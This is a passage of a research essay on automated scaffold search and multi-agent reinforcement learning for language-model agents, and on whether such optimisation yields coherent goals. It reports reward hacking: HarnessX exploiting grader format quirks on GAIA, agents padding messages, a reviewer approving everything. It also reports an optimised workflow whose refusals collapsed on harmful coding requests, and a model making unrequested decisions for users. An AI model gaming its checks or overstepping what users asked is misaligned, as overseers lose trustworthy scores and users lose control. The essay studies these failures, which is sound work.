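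| ADIAS | All the agent's code, but at most three components per round | Has a model pick the parent that best suits the fault it wants to fix | 10 |

In these experiments, even a hyperagent, which can rewrite its own method of improvement, can't change how the experimenters score it. In the main experiments, it also can't change how they choose parent agents.

Companies have begun to build agents this way. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from Meta whose prompts, tools and configuration came from an automated loop of building, testing and revising. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 52.7% of the tasks on SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of 731 software problems, compared with 43.6% for an established research scaffold. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the automated revisions from the effect of the underlying platform, which people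 designed.

### Do earlier designs help later ones?

Small improvements can add up over many rounds only if new designs build on earlier successes. If the archive of earlier designs doesn't help the proposer make better ones, the search is just best-of-$n$ sampling.

El and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what the proposer sees. These are average scores across four question-answering benchmarks, with three runs of each method:

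| Designs shown to the proposer | Best design, training tasks | Same design, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs, as in ADAS | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

Every version of the search beat the best starting design, which scored 49.0 on the held-out tasks. But showing the proposer the whole archive gave worse results than ignoring everything the search had produced. Building on the seven best designs gave a slightly stronger pool on the training tasks, but not on the held-out ones.

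The archive in this experiment held code and scores, which may not be enough to learn from. Lee and colleagues varied the information available to the Meta-Harness proposer on text classification. With earlier code and scores, the designs had a median accuracy of 34.6%, about the same as with independent sampling (34.0%). Adding written summaries made almost no difference. With the full logs of earlier runs, the median rose to 50.0%.

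One search on command-line tasks suggests how logs help a proposer work out which changes helped or hurt. The proposer's first two candidates combined structural fixes with prompt changes, and both did worse than the starting scaffold. The proposer guessed that the prompt changes were to blame and tested the structural fixes alone. After further setbacks, it switched to a safer addition, which produced the best candidate of the run.

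More logs don't always help, though. Jiang and colleagues replaced ADIAS's list of failures with a raw archive of designs, logs and diagnostic reports, and its average score on three benchmarks fell from 88.8 to 52.7. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the agent kept entering "get quartz" when the game required "get 1 quartz". With the raw archive, the search kept returning to two old high-scoring designs and tried other fixes, but never identified the missing number as the problem. The full version of ADIAS recorded the repeated error and fixed it.

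ADIAS can also build on a design that doesn't have the highest score. A version that always returned to the top scorer averaged 73.8. If a repair fixed one fault but lowered the total score, that version abandoned the code and had to write the useful part again on another branch. A half-finished switch from convention X to Y would be lost in the same way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses a similar problem by guiding its search with a measure of all of a design's descendants.

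Hyperagents also depended on their archive. When each new version replaced the previous one, the median test score was 0 on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers and 0.116 on a robotics task. With the archive, the scores were 0.710 and 0.372.

Evidence from a neighbouring field is less favourable to elaborate search rules. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) studies searches for programs that solve scientific and engineering problems. It cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline. Together, these experiments suggest that improvements accumulate when the proposer can work out why a design failed, and that an archive alone doesn't guarantee this.

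### How the designs do on new tasks

The Meta-Harness scaffold for text classification averaged 73.1% on nine datasets not used in the search, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed scaffold. A scaffold that retrieves solved problems raised accuracy on 200 new olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4% and one of the scaffolds the search started from scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks.

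Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a similar design search, called AHE, on held-out tasks. They divided a corrected version of the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a winner and 34 for the final test. Five rounds of AHE left average success across three models unchanged at 63.2%. Five rounds is a short search, and with only 34 test tasks and two runs per model, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

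Repeated attempts with the original scaffold solved more tasks than the search, even on the search's training tasks, so most of the search's apparent progress came from having several tries. When Wang and colleagues ran the original scaffold five times per task and kept any run that passed the tests, it solved 82.0% of the tasks. The search solved 79.0%, counting a success in any of its five rounds, and its best single scaffold solved 69.7% with one attempt per task.

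The same researchers found much larger gains in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to discover the rules and aim of each game by playing it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 on average with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its own memory, tools and skills as it played. It wrote tools to guide its exploration, including one named "frame_diff". This looks more like goal pursuit than anything on Terminal-Bench, because the system built new tools for a situation it had not met before. But it made these changes while playing a single game, and no outer optimizer had selected it for doing so. The result is therefore evidence of what a capable model does when it can edit its scaffold.

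ADIAS averaged 78.4 on held-out tasks from five interactive benchmarks, compared with 62.6 for hyperagents, 52.2 for a hand-written agent and 40.0 for Meta-Harness. Jiang and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, for ten rounds each. ADIAS starts by searching for public information about the task, and without that step its lead over hyperagents on three of the benchmarks shrinks from 20.5 points to 4.6.

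Of these experiments, the robotics test in *Hyperagents* is the most similar to the project without tests in the bug-fixing example. During the search, the agent wrote reward functions that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. In the final test, it had to write one that maximized the height of the robot's torso. Copying the old solution would fail because rewards for walking don't make a robot jump. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that produced jumping, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and colleagues had customized by hand often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall. The hyperagents' median score was 0.372 and the customized version's was 0.348, a difference that was not statistically significant.

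Over the rounds, the hyperagents had built up notes on valid variables and sensible reward sizes, which are useful for either task. The task description supplied the new objective, so the test shows that the system could find new ways to follow a new instruction. It leaves open whether the system would keep to one objective when its instructions didn't spell it out.

The improvement procedure also transferred. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them design graders for olympiad mathematics solutions. The hyperagents produced substantial improvements within 50 rounds, while the original procedure had a median gain of zero. The evolved procedure had developed general techniques, such as tracking performance and keeping a persistent memory. Some of the measured improvement came from correcting the answer format, because the starting grader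 scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format.

### Fifteen tests of HarnessX

In each round of HarnessX, a language model condenses the logs, plans changes, writes candidate edits and criticizes them. An edit must then pass fixed checks to be accepted. One check rejects any edit that makes the system fail a task it previously solved. A task counts as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeds.

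*HarnessX* reports results for three models on household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), questions that require web searches and other tools (GAIA), bug repair (SWE-bench Verified) and customer service (τ³-Bench). The figures are success rates before the search and in its best round:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 83.6 → 94.8 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 53.0 → 97.0 |
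| WebShop | 60.0 → 76.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 36.0 → 49.0 |
| GAIA | 73.8 → 83.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 20.3 → 37.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.4 → 87.3 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 41.8 |
| τ³-Bench | 89.6 → 95.0 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 93.5 → 94.6 |

The average gain over the 15 model-benchmark pairs is 14.5 points. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model on four of the five benchmarks, gained 18.7 points on average, compared with 14.3 for GPT-5.4 and 10.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A scaffold can supply behaviors that a weaker model lacks, such as breaking a chore into steps. The pattern has exceptions. Qwen gained the least of the three models on WebShop and had almost no room to improve on τ³-Bench.

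A user would probably get smaller gains than these. The search trained and tested on the same tasks, and the table gives the best round, which was not always the last. GPT-5.4 reached 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the third round but dropped to 50.9% by the fifth.

The failure analysis explains some of these reversals. On the telecom part of τ³-Bench, HarnessX added a "reminder" rule to Claude Sonnet's scaffold in each of five consecutive rounds. Success rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later rules conflicted with earlier ones. The model that reviews edits detected that all five were the same type but still approved a sixth, and success fell to 80.7%. Two rounds later, HarnessX replaced all the reminders with a structural change, and success recovered.

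This is the clearest case so far of changes that help individually and hurt when combined. The check for lost tasks is poor at detecting such conflicts early. If the chance of success on one attempt falls from 90% to 60%, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds falls only from 99% to 84%. Selection removed the conflict only after it had grown large enough to show up in the score.

On ALFWorld, the search stalled for a different reason. Between the fourth and seventh rounds, it made mostly small prompt changes, each worth less than a point. Of the tasks it predicted an edit would fix, the share that improved fell from 80% in the third round to zero by the seventh.

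HarnessX also hacked its score. One edit added a tool that raised Claude Sonnet's GAIA accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. The tool improved retrieval for most of the newly solved questions, but some answers passed because they exploited regularities in the format that the grader accepted. This showed up in the logs one round later, and a further edit restricted the tool to answers that a second retrieval could confirm. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine have also reported that it sometimes gamed its metric. Such opportunities are common. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found exploitable flaws in several graders that earlier work had used.

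### One scaffold or several?

GAIA mixes many kinds of question, and a single scaffold with GPT-5.4 never improved on its starting score of 73.8% (76 of 103 questions). By the fifteenth round its score had fallen to 49.5% (51 questions), although the checks should have rejected any edit that made a solved task fail. *HarnessX* attributes the decline to many small losses of reliability that the two-attempt test did not detect.

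The researchers then let the search keep several variants of the scaffold. When an edit improved results on some questions and worsened them on others, the system created a new variant with the edit and kept the old one. It sent each question to the variant that had done best on similar questions in earlier rounds. The success rate rose to 87.4% and did not fall back. The search used 108 million tokens, compared with 144 million for the single-scaffold search. A simpler search that used one agent instead of the four-stage process reached 86.4% when it also kept several variants, so most of the benefit probably came from separating the variants.

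Several variants can share one goal. A researcher uses different methods to answer questions about a spreadsheet and a photograph, but tries to answer both correctly. The variants could also be branches of one program that first checks the type of question, so storing them in separate files has no bearing on coherence.

The important question is whether the variants make the same trade-offs. If the variant for spreadsheets used calls on a check that barely helped, while the one for web searches skipped a much more useful check, the system would be fragmented in the sense relevant to coherence arguments. *HarnessX* doesn't report a test of this kind.

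Routing tasks to separate scaffold variants removes some of the pressure to resolve conflicts between rules. Two conflicting rules in a single scaffold lower its score until the search finds a way to reconcile them, perhaps by working out when each applies. If the rules are in different variants, both can survive indefinitely because they are never used together. The resulting specialization may be sensible, but the search can produce it without finding the principle behind it.

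The system's handling of new questions also weakens the case for specialization. According to *HarnessX*, the system sends any question from outside the training set to the variant with the best overall record. It doesn't identify the type of question, so the division of labour applies only to training questions. The 87.4% was measured on those same questions, so some of it may reflect memorization of which variant suits which question.

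Ordinary design searches may produce designs too similar to offer much choice. El and colleagues found that designs from a single search tended to succeed on the same questions, especially when the proposer built on the best earlier designs. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one design could answer, was widest when the proposer ignored the archive of earlier designs. Their main measure of similarity rises with accuracy, since two designs that each solve 90% of questions must solve mostly the same ones, but a second measure without this bias showed similar trends.

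### When a search repays its cost

El and colleagues also asked how long a developer would have to use a new design before the search paid for itself. Let the search cost $C_0$, and let the new design cost $c$ per task and solve a share $a$ of tasks, compared with $c_0$ and $a_0$ for the old one. The cost per correct answer is equal after

$$n = \frac{C_0}{c_0\,\dfrac{a}{a_0} - c}$$

tasks. If the denominator is zero or negative, the new design never catches up.

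Suppose an old bug-fixing agent repairs 60% of bugs at \$1 per attempt, and a \$1,500 search finds one that repairs 72% at \$1.10. Including the search, the new agent's total cost per repaired bug matches the old one's after 15,000 attempts. El and colleagues found roughly the same break-even point on two of their four benchmarks. On the other two, the new designs never recovered the cost of the search because they cost more to run and their gains were too small.

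This measure doesn't include the value of a correct answer. If each extra repair saves the company \$50, the new agent in the example brings in \$5.90 more per bug and recovers the cost of the search after about 250 bugs. Developers with valuable tasks will often have good reason to run these searches, but a hand-written design may still be better for low-value, routine questions.

### An ensemble that rarely refuses

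A design search can also change behaviour that the score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow to optimize a coding workflow built around the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a single model call and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a collection of programming problems. The researchers tested the system before and after the search with requests for harmful code from a separate benchmark. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

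The winning workflow makes three independent attempts at a problem, and an ensemble step chooses among them, favoring the most complete. That preference is sensible for ordinary programming problems, but it works against caution when the request is harmful. In one case, the ensemble step chose code that fully communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation that only printed messages.

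Simple arithmetic could account for most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble step always prefers an attempt that doesn't refuse, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Assuming independence is crude, because a model is likely to refuse some requests consistently, but the calculation shows how much the system's refusal rate depends on the rule for combining attempts. If one refusal were enough to stop the system, it would refuse $1 - 0.637^3$, or about 74% of the time, with the same model. So the composite system's apparent attitude to harmful requests can't be inferred from that of its individual calls.

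AFlow scored workflows by how many programming problems they solved, so complying with harmful requests did not improve a workflow's score. The rule it selected for choosing among answers worked on HumanEval but did damage when the system applied it to a different kind of request. This result therefore shouldn't be read as the system acquiring a harmful goal. We would also expect a system pursuing harm to try to get around refusals, but the workflow doesn't do this when all three attempts refuse.

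Shao and colleagues added a safety instruction to the ensemble step. Refusals rose to 13.1% and successful harmful requests fell to 77.5%, so the instruction undid only a small part of the change.

### The five conditions

Design search comes closer than prompt optimization to meeting the five conditions for selection toward coherence. It scores the whole system, and one edit can change several parts together, although HarnessX often drifted toward small prompt changes and ADIAS allows only three components per round. Inconsistency still goes unpenalized unless it affects the score. On ALFWorld, the evolved scaffold used about 60% more tokens per task with no penalty, whereas Meta-Harness can treat prompt length as a second objective. Trials are still few, with 15 training episodes per round in ADIAS and 103 GAIA questions with two attempts each in HarnessX. That is enough to detect a collapse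 of 14 points but not the gradual losses that led to one. Variety is the most interesting condition because a single goal should be most useful when tasks differ widely. On GAIA, the most mixed of HarnessX's benchmarks, the search made progress by splitting the scaffold into variants, and nobody has yet tested whether those variants share a consistent set of preferences.

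## Reinforcement learning across many calls

Unlike the optimizers in the last two sections, RL changes the model's weights, so it can change habits that no prompt mentions. The main obstacle is that a rollout can contain hundreds of calls but usually gets only one score, at the end.

### GRPO with four rollouts

GRPO, the method that GEPA outscored in the prompt experiments, is the default in most research on training several agents together, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by Chenchen Zhang. It works in four steps:

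1. Run the current model several times on the same task.
2. Score each run.
3. Compare each score with the average of the group.
4. Adjust the weights so that the text the model wrote in above-average runs becomes more likely, and the text it wrote in below-average runs less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each run an "advantage",

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of run $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the bug-fixing agent attempts the invoicing repair four times and only the third attempt passes the hidden tests. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful run gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed run gets −0.58.

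An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score and uses its prediction as the baseline. GRPO avoids training the second network by using the group's mean score instead, but the agent learns nothing when all the runs in a group get the same score. With four runs per task, that happens 32% of the time if the agent succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, and 81% if it succeeds on one in twenty.

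The runs come from a slightly earlier version of the model than the one being updated, so most variants also limit how far one batch can move the weights. In *HarnessX*'s version, a successful run stops changing the weights once the model has become 20% more likely to produce it. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation and ignores any token whose probability has moved too far in either direction.

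### One rollout, many prompts

Four attempts at a mathematics problem all start from the same prompt. In the bug-fixing agent, only the planner's calls have the same prompt in every run. The executor's first prompt contains the plan, which differs from run to run, and its later prompts contain different tool outputs. One run may finish after ten calls and another after forty.

The simplest solution is to treat the whole rollout as one long reply and give every call the rollout's advantage. Ziems and colleagues instead compare each call with the corresponding calls in the other rollouts. Neither approach fully separates a call's quality from the quality of what came before it. An executor that receives a bad plan will look worse than one that receives a good plan, even if it does better work.

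Averaging planner and executor calls together causes a further problem. Suppose four runs each have one planner call. The successful run also has ten executor calls, and the three failed runs have forty each. If we pool all 134 calls, only 11 belong to the successful run, so the mean score per call is 0.08. The successful plan then gets 0.92 (before dividing by the standard deviation) and the failed plans get −0.08 each. These add up to +0.67, so the update makes the four sampled plans more likely overall, although three of them led to failure. If we average over the planner's calls alone, the successful plan gets 0.75 and the failed plans get −0.25 each, which add up to zero.

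The excess favours no particular plan, so it mostly cancels out over many groups, but it makes each update noisier. The Dr. MAS method deals with this by normalizing each agent's scores separately. The central finding of Zhang's multi-agent survey is that ordinary GRPO becomes unstable with several agents, and that tuning the training settings alone doesn't fix this.

### Credit diffusion

Suppose that in the second run the planner correctly identifies the function that compares the dates. The executor repairs it, but its last edit breaks another feature. The run fails, so GRPO gives the planner's call the same −0.58 as the edit that caused the failure. In the successful third run, a reviewer that approved the repair without reading it gets 1.73. Spreading one result over every call in this way is known as credit diffusion.

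Credit assignment becomes a more serious problem as runs get longer. A second survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), cites a software engineering setup in which the average run had about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call on the third turn makes such a run fail, a single reward for the whole run penalizes dozens of correct later calls just as much as the wrong one.

GRPO can still learn from such runs. If good plans lead to more successes, they will appear more often in runs with positive advantages, which will outweigh the misplaced penalties over time. But small effects again take many trials to detect. If the agent succeeds about half the time and we compare equal numbers of runs with and without some habit, a gain of 20 percentage points reaches two standard errors after about 100 runs in total, and a gain of 2 points after about 10,000. RL should therefore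 correct a large conflict between planner and reviewer much sooner than a slight one, though most single decisions in a run of 64 turns probably have small effects.

Reading the logs more carefully doesn't always help, because they may not contain enough information to determine even whether a kind of call helps or hurts. Zhang proves this with a small construction, applied here to the bug-fixing agent. If the agent calls the reviewer on half its tasks and every repair succeeds, two opposite effects would produce identical logs. Perhaps the reviewer rescued all the repairs it reviewed and would have made no difference to the others, so calling it would raise success by 50 points on average. Or perhaps it made no difference to the repairs it reviewed and would have ruined the others, so calling it would lower success by 50 points on average.

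An experiment can separate the two cases. The researcher restores the exact state before the call, then continues the run once with the reviewer and once without. Zhang shows that if the rest of the procedure is the same for both branches, the average difference over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the reviewer's effect. Feeding the old conversation back to the model is not enough to restore the exact state, because that state also includes files and running programs.

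### Ways to divide the credit

Researchers have tried to give more precise credit to almost every part of a composite system. These are some of the methods that the multi-agent survey classifies:

| Method | What training changes | How it assigns credit |
|---|---|---|
| MATPO | One model that plays two roles | By role, and by whether tool calls helped the final result |
| MAGRPO | A team of agents | By the team's result, compared across a group of runs |
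| Dr. MAS | A team of agents | By the team's result, normalized for each agent |
| MALT | Agents with specialized roles | By role, with a trained grader for intermediate steps |
| SHARP | A team of agents | By each agent's average marginal contribution |
| C3 | A team of agents | By message, compared with alternative messages |
| Agent Lightning | The model inside an existing scaffold | By turn and tool call |
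| Context-Folding | A model that compresses its own side work | By branch of the work |

SHARP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could join. In the convention example, the success rate was 60% with X, 20% with a mismatch and 90% with Y. The planner's switch lowers the success rate by 40 points if it comes first and raises it by 70 if it comes second, so the planner's Shapley value is the average, +15 points. The executor's is the same. Both parts therefore get credit for a switch that would look harmful if we judged either part alone. However, the system must try all the combinations before it can assign this credit.

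C3 is meant for runs in which a few messages matter far more than the rest. A critic's message explaining why a plan will fail can make a 1,500-step run succeed when it would otherwise have failed, but under uniform credit that message would get no more credit than a routine one.

In Agent Lightning, the existing scaffold carries out tasks and stores the records, and a separate program uses them to train the model. The scaffold determines both what the model sees and what it can do, but it stays fixed during training. Only the model adapts, and it may come to fit its scaffold very closely. The survey argues that a model trained in a different scaffold is, in practice, a different policy, and finds that most researchers train in a purpose-built environment and then deploy in another.

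Context-Folding trains a model to manage its own context, which the scaffold usually handles. The executor might search thirty files on a side branch, then fold that branch into a short result before it continues. In the bug-fixing agent, the rules for the memory file determine what is kept. With learned folding, the model makes part of that decision, and training can improve it along with the rest of the model's behaviour.

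More detailed rewards make learning faster but give the model more ways to cheat. For example, agents can write longer messages when a grader scores their messages, or make redundant tool calls when successful calls earn points. Methods with many extra rewards tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few, but the survey presents this only as a hypothesis because the methods use different tests. In all the surveyed methods that combine several rewards, researchers set the weights by hand. A planner trained this way pursues a compromise that its developers chose, which may differ from the compromise in the reviewer's reward.

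Within its collection, which runs to May 2026, the survey found no method that combines explicit credit at every level and none that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop. The outcome of the earlier checkpoint example depended on that decision, because the executor had to either submit or keep working.

### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward can also produce an agent that does very little but receives the same reward as the others. Older work on multi-agent RL calls this the lazy-agent problem, and the survey lists it as a recurring failure in language model teams.

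The bug-fixing agent's reviewer could easily learn to approve everything. Suppose careful reviews raise the success rate from 70% to 72%. As in the earlier calculation, it would take thousands of runs to distinguish this difference from chance. If training also rewards short replies, approving everything increases the reward immediately. The executor may then learn to work without useful objections, which makes careful reviews even less beneficial.

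If the reviewer adds nothing, a system with one consistent set of preferences would stop calling it, so inactivity isn't always a sign of incoherence. Inactivity is worrying when the team would do better if the reviewer worked and the executor used its objections, but neither change helps by itself. One response is to assign credit by marginal contribution, as SHARP does. Moonshot met a version of this problem in which the agent in charge stopped delegating.

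### Moonshot's Parallel-Agent RL

Moonshot AI has published the clearest industrial account of training an agent to manage other agents. The company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* traces the idea to an employee who was automating the collection of stock market information. When she reached the hundredth line of if-else rules, she realized that she was writing a multi-agent system by hand.

In the resulting system, an orchestrator splits up a task, creates subagents for the parts and combines their results. It decides for itself whether to work in parallel and how to divide the task. The version in *Kimi K2.5* can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

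Parallel-Agent RL trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies from an earlier stage of the model's training, and the orchestrator receives their reports as observations, much as it would receive a web page. *Kimi K2.5* explains that the subagents are kept fixed because training them at the same time would be unstable, and because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which of them did well. Moonshot starts with small subagents to save computing time and moves to larger ones later.

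The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures whether the task succeeded and how good the result is. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work alone. The orchestrator can exploit this reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the third term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero.

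Serial collapse resembles being stuck at convention X. An orchestrator that delegates badly does worse than one that works alone, so training penalizes early attempts at delegation before the orchestrator can get good at it. The extra terms temporarily reward delegation, and removing them leaves a single score for the final result. Some of their influence may remain, because if two ways of working earn the same final score, training doesn't push the orchestrator away from the one it learned first.

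Moonshot limits the orchestrator's time in "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Suppose the orchestrator starts three subagents that need 4, 9 and 5 steps, then two more that need 3 each. The count is $(1+9)+(1+3)=14$, although the system takes 26 steps in all. Splitting the 9-step job into jobs of 5 and 4 steps lowers the count to 10, but adding twenty trivial subagents doesn't lower it.

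The training tasks include no instruction to work in parallel. Some involve many independent searches and others several lines of reasoning, so an agent that did everything in sequence would struggle to finish within its budget. The orchestrator has to discover that delegating helps it get the result, which is closer to goal pursuit than following a written rule is. But Moonshot built these tasks to favour delegation, so an orchestrator with a general habit of delegating would also score well. A better test would include tasks where splitting up the work makes the result worse.

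Freezing the subagents limits how well the parts of the system can fit together. The orchestrator can learn to write requests that suit the subagents' habits, but they can't adapt to it. In terms of team theory, the training looks for one member's best response to the others. *Kimi K2.5* supports freezing the subagents only with arguments, so it is hard to say how much performance, if any, Moonshot gives up by not training them together with the orchestrator.

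The published results don't isolate the effect of training either. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, Moonshot AI reports 33.3% accuracy for the swarm and 15.9% for a single agent. It also reports about 40% fewer critical steps than with a baseline context-management method. But the technical report lists 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent on the same benchmark, so the lower figures must come from a different model or setup. Comparing a swarm with a single agent also doesn't measure how much training improves the orchestrator.

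### A price on wasted words

Moonshot's general RL method penalizes wasted tokens, which most of the optimizers in earlier sections don't do. It uses a method called Toggle, which alternates between two kinds of training phase. In one, a correct answer counts only if it stays within a token budget, which Moonshot sets from the lengths of the model's own correct answers to that problem. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other phase, the model can write as much as the general limit allows. Moonshot added this second phase because models trained under a strict budget tended to cut their reasoning short even when they were later allowed more tokens.

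In tests on an earlier model, Toggle reduced output by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. After training only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote less on tests of science and general knowledge, and its accuracy on them fell slightly.

Coherence arguments predict pressure against this kind of loss, and here the model also wrote less on subjects outside the training tasks. But the result concerns how much one model writes, and doesn't show whether a planner and an executor would agree on how many calls a review justifies.

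### What later Kimi models add

Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot AI still describes the subagents as frozen during training and compares them to players on a football team where only the coach learns.

Kimi K3 followed in July. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an independent commentary, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, then distilled them into one model by training it to imitate them.

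Distillation combines the habits of nine teachers in one model but doesn't necessarily reconcile them, because it trains the final model to imitate whichever teacher is relevant to the task. If the coding teacher checks its work at every step and the general teacher rarely does, the final model can learn to do either, depending on the task. That difference may be appropriate, or it may be an inconsistency that no score shared across tasks has revealed.

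The commentary also reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. These are isolated environments where an agent can safely run programs. Saving a sandbox's state took 133 milliseconds and restoring it took 49. These speeds make the experiment with and without the reviewer much more practical, although each branch still has to run to the end.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot used substantially more RL for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October model, and ran it jointly across hundreds of task domains. Joint training on such different tasks should favour habits that work in many of them. But a very large model may also have room for separate habits in each domain, so variety alone doesn't settle whether it learns shared habits or separate ones.

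### Training the model and the scaffold together

*HarnessX*, whose design search appeared in the previous section, also has a version that trains the model. Both kinds of change happen in every round:

1. The current model and scaffold attempt the tasks, and a fixed grader scores the runs.
2. The system adds the runs to a store that holds the last four rounds.
3. A language model reads the stored runs and proposes an edit to the scaffold, which must pass the usual checks.
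4. GRPO updates the model's weights from the same runs.
5. The new model and the new scaffold start the next round together.

Running the agent takes more compute than any other part of this kind of training, so updating the model's weights on the same runs used to edit the scaffold adds fairly little. Neither change reflects the other until the next round.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen3.5-9B on 103 GAIA questions and 100 WebShop tasks:

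| | Scaffold only, best round | Scaffold and model, best round | Scaffold only, last round | Scaffold and model, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37.4 | 41.7 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| WebShop | 49.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 |

Training the model added 4.3 points on GAIA and 5.0 on WebShop in the best rounds, an average of 4.7, or about five tasks on each benchmark. If the two systems had faced independent sets of tasks, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about seven points. But they faced the same tasks, which reduces the noise, and the jointly trained system stayed level or ahead in every round after the fourth, so the gain is probably real for these tasks. It may not carry over to other tasks, because training and testing used the same ones.

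*HarnessX* argues that changing the scaffold and training the model can each improve an agent only so far alone. A scaffold can't supply reasoning that the model lacks, and a model can't practise using tools that its scaffold doesn't offer. The experiment supports only the claim about scaffold changes, since it didn't include training the model with a fixed scaffold. That might have helped just as much as doing both.

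The result is also harder to interpret because GRPO compares all recent runs on a task, including runs with different scaffolds. Suppose the old scaffold succeeds in one of four runs and the new one in three of four. The group's mean is 0.5, so runs with the new scaffold get an average advantage of +0.25 before scaling, and runs with the old one get −0.25. The researchers want this contrast because they expect the model to learn the better scaffold's strategies. But a bonus that goes to every run with the new scaffold doesn't show which of the model's replies were better. Most of the useful comparisons may still be between runs with the same scaffold.

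### Does the scaffold move into the model?

If training continues in this direction, the model may take over so many of the scaffold's functions that little of the system would remain outside the model. Moonshot's orchestrator already makes decisions that an engineer once wrote as if-else rules, and Context-Folding replaces some of the memory rules with the model's own decisions.

BrowseComp scores provide some evidence of how much a scaffold's memory management still matters. In *Kimi K2.5*, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.9% when the scaffold cleared old material from the model's context. Kimi K3 scored 90.4% without context management and 91.2% when the scaffold compressed long histories, according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). Context management thus removed 36% of K2.5's errors and 8% of K3's. K3 can accept about a million tokens at once, roughly four times as many as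 K2.5, so better hardware and architecture account for part of the change. RL may not be the main cause.

K3 also scores about the same in two scaffolds on DeepSWE, the software engineering benchmark, with 67.5% in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3% in a research scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. This difference is far smaller than the sixfold gap between scaffolds that Lee and colleagues cite, although that figure is for another benchmark and probably includes some poor scaffolds.

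However, Moonshot AI warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if a scaffold doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. Moonshot trained K3 with its reasoning history always present, and the model came to depend on it. Training can therefore make a model dependent on one part of a scaffold even if it removes the need for another part.

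The launch post lists "excessive proactiveness" as another limitation. K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request, because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks. This could be an early sign that the model steers toward an outcome in situations that training didn't cover, but a habit of carrying on without asking would produce the same behavior. Moonshot advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the prompt or an instruction file, so these developers would also be using the scaffold to restrain the model.

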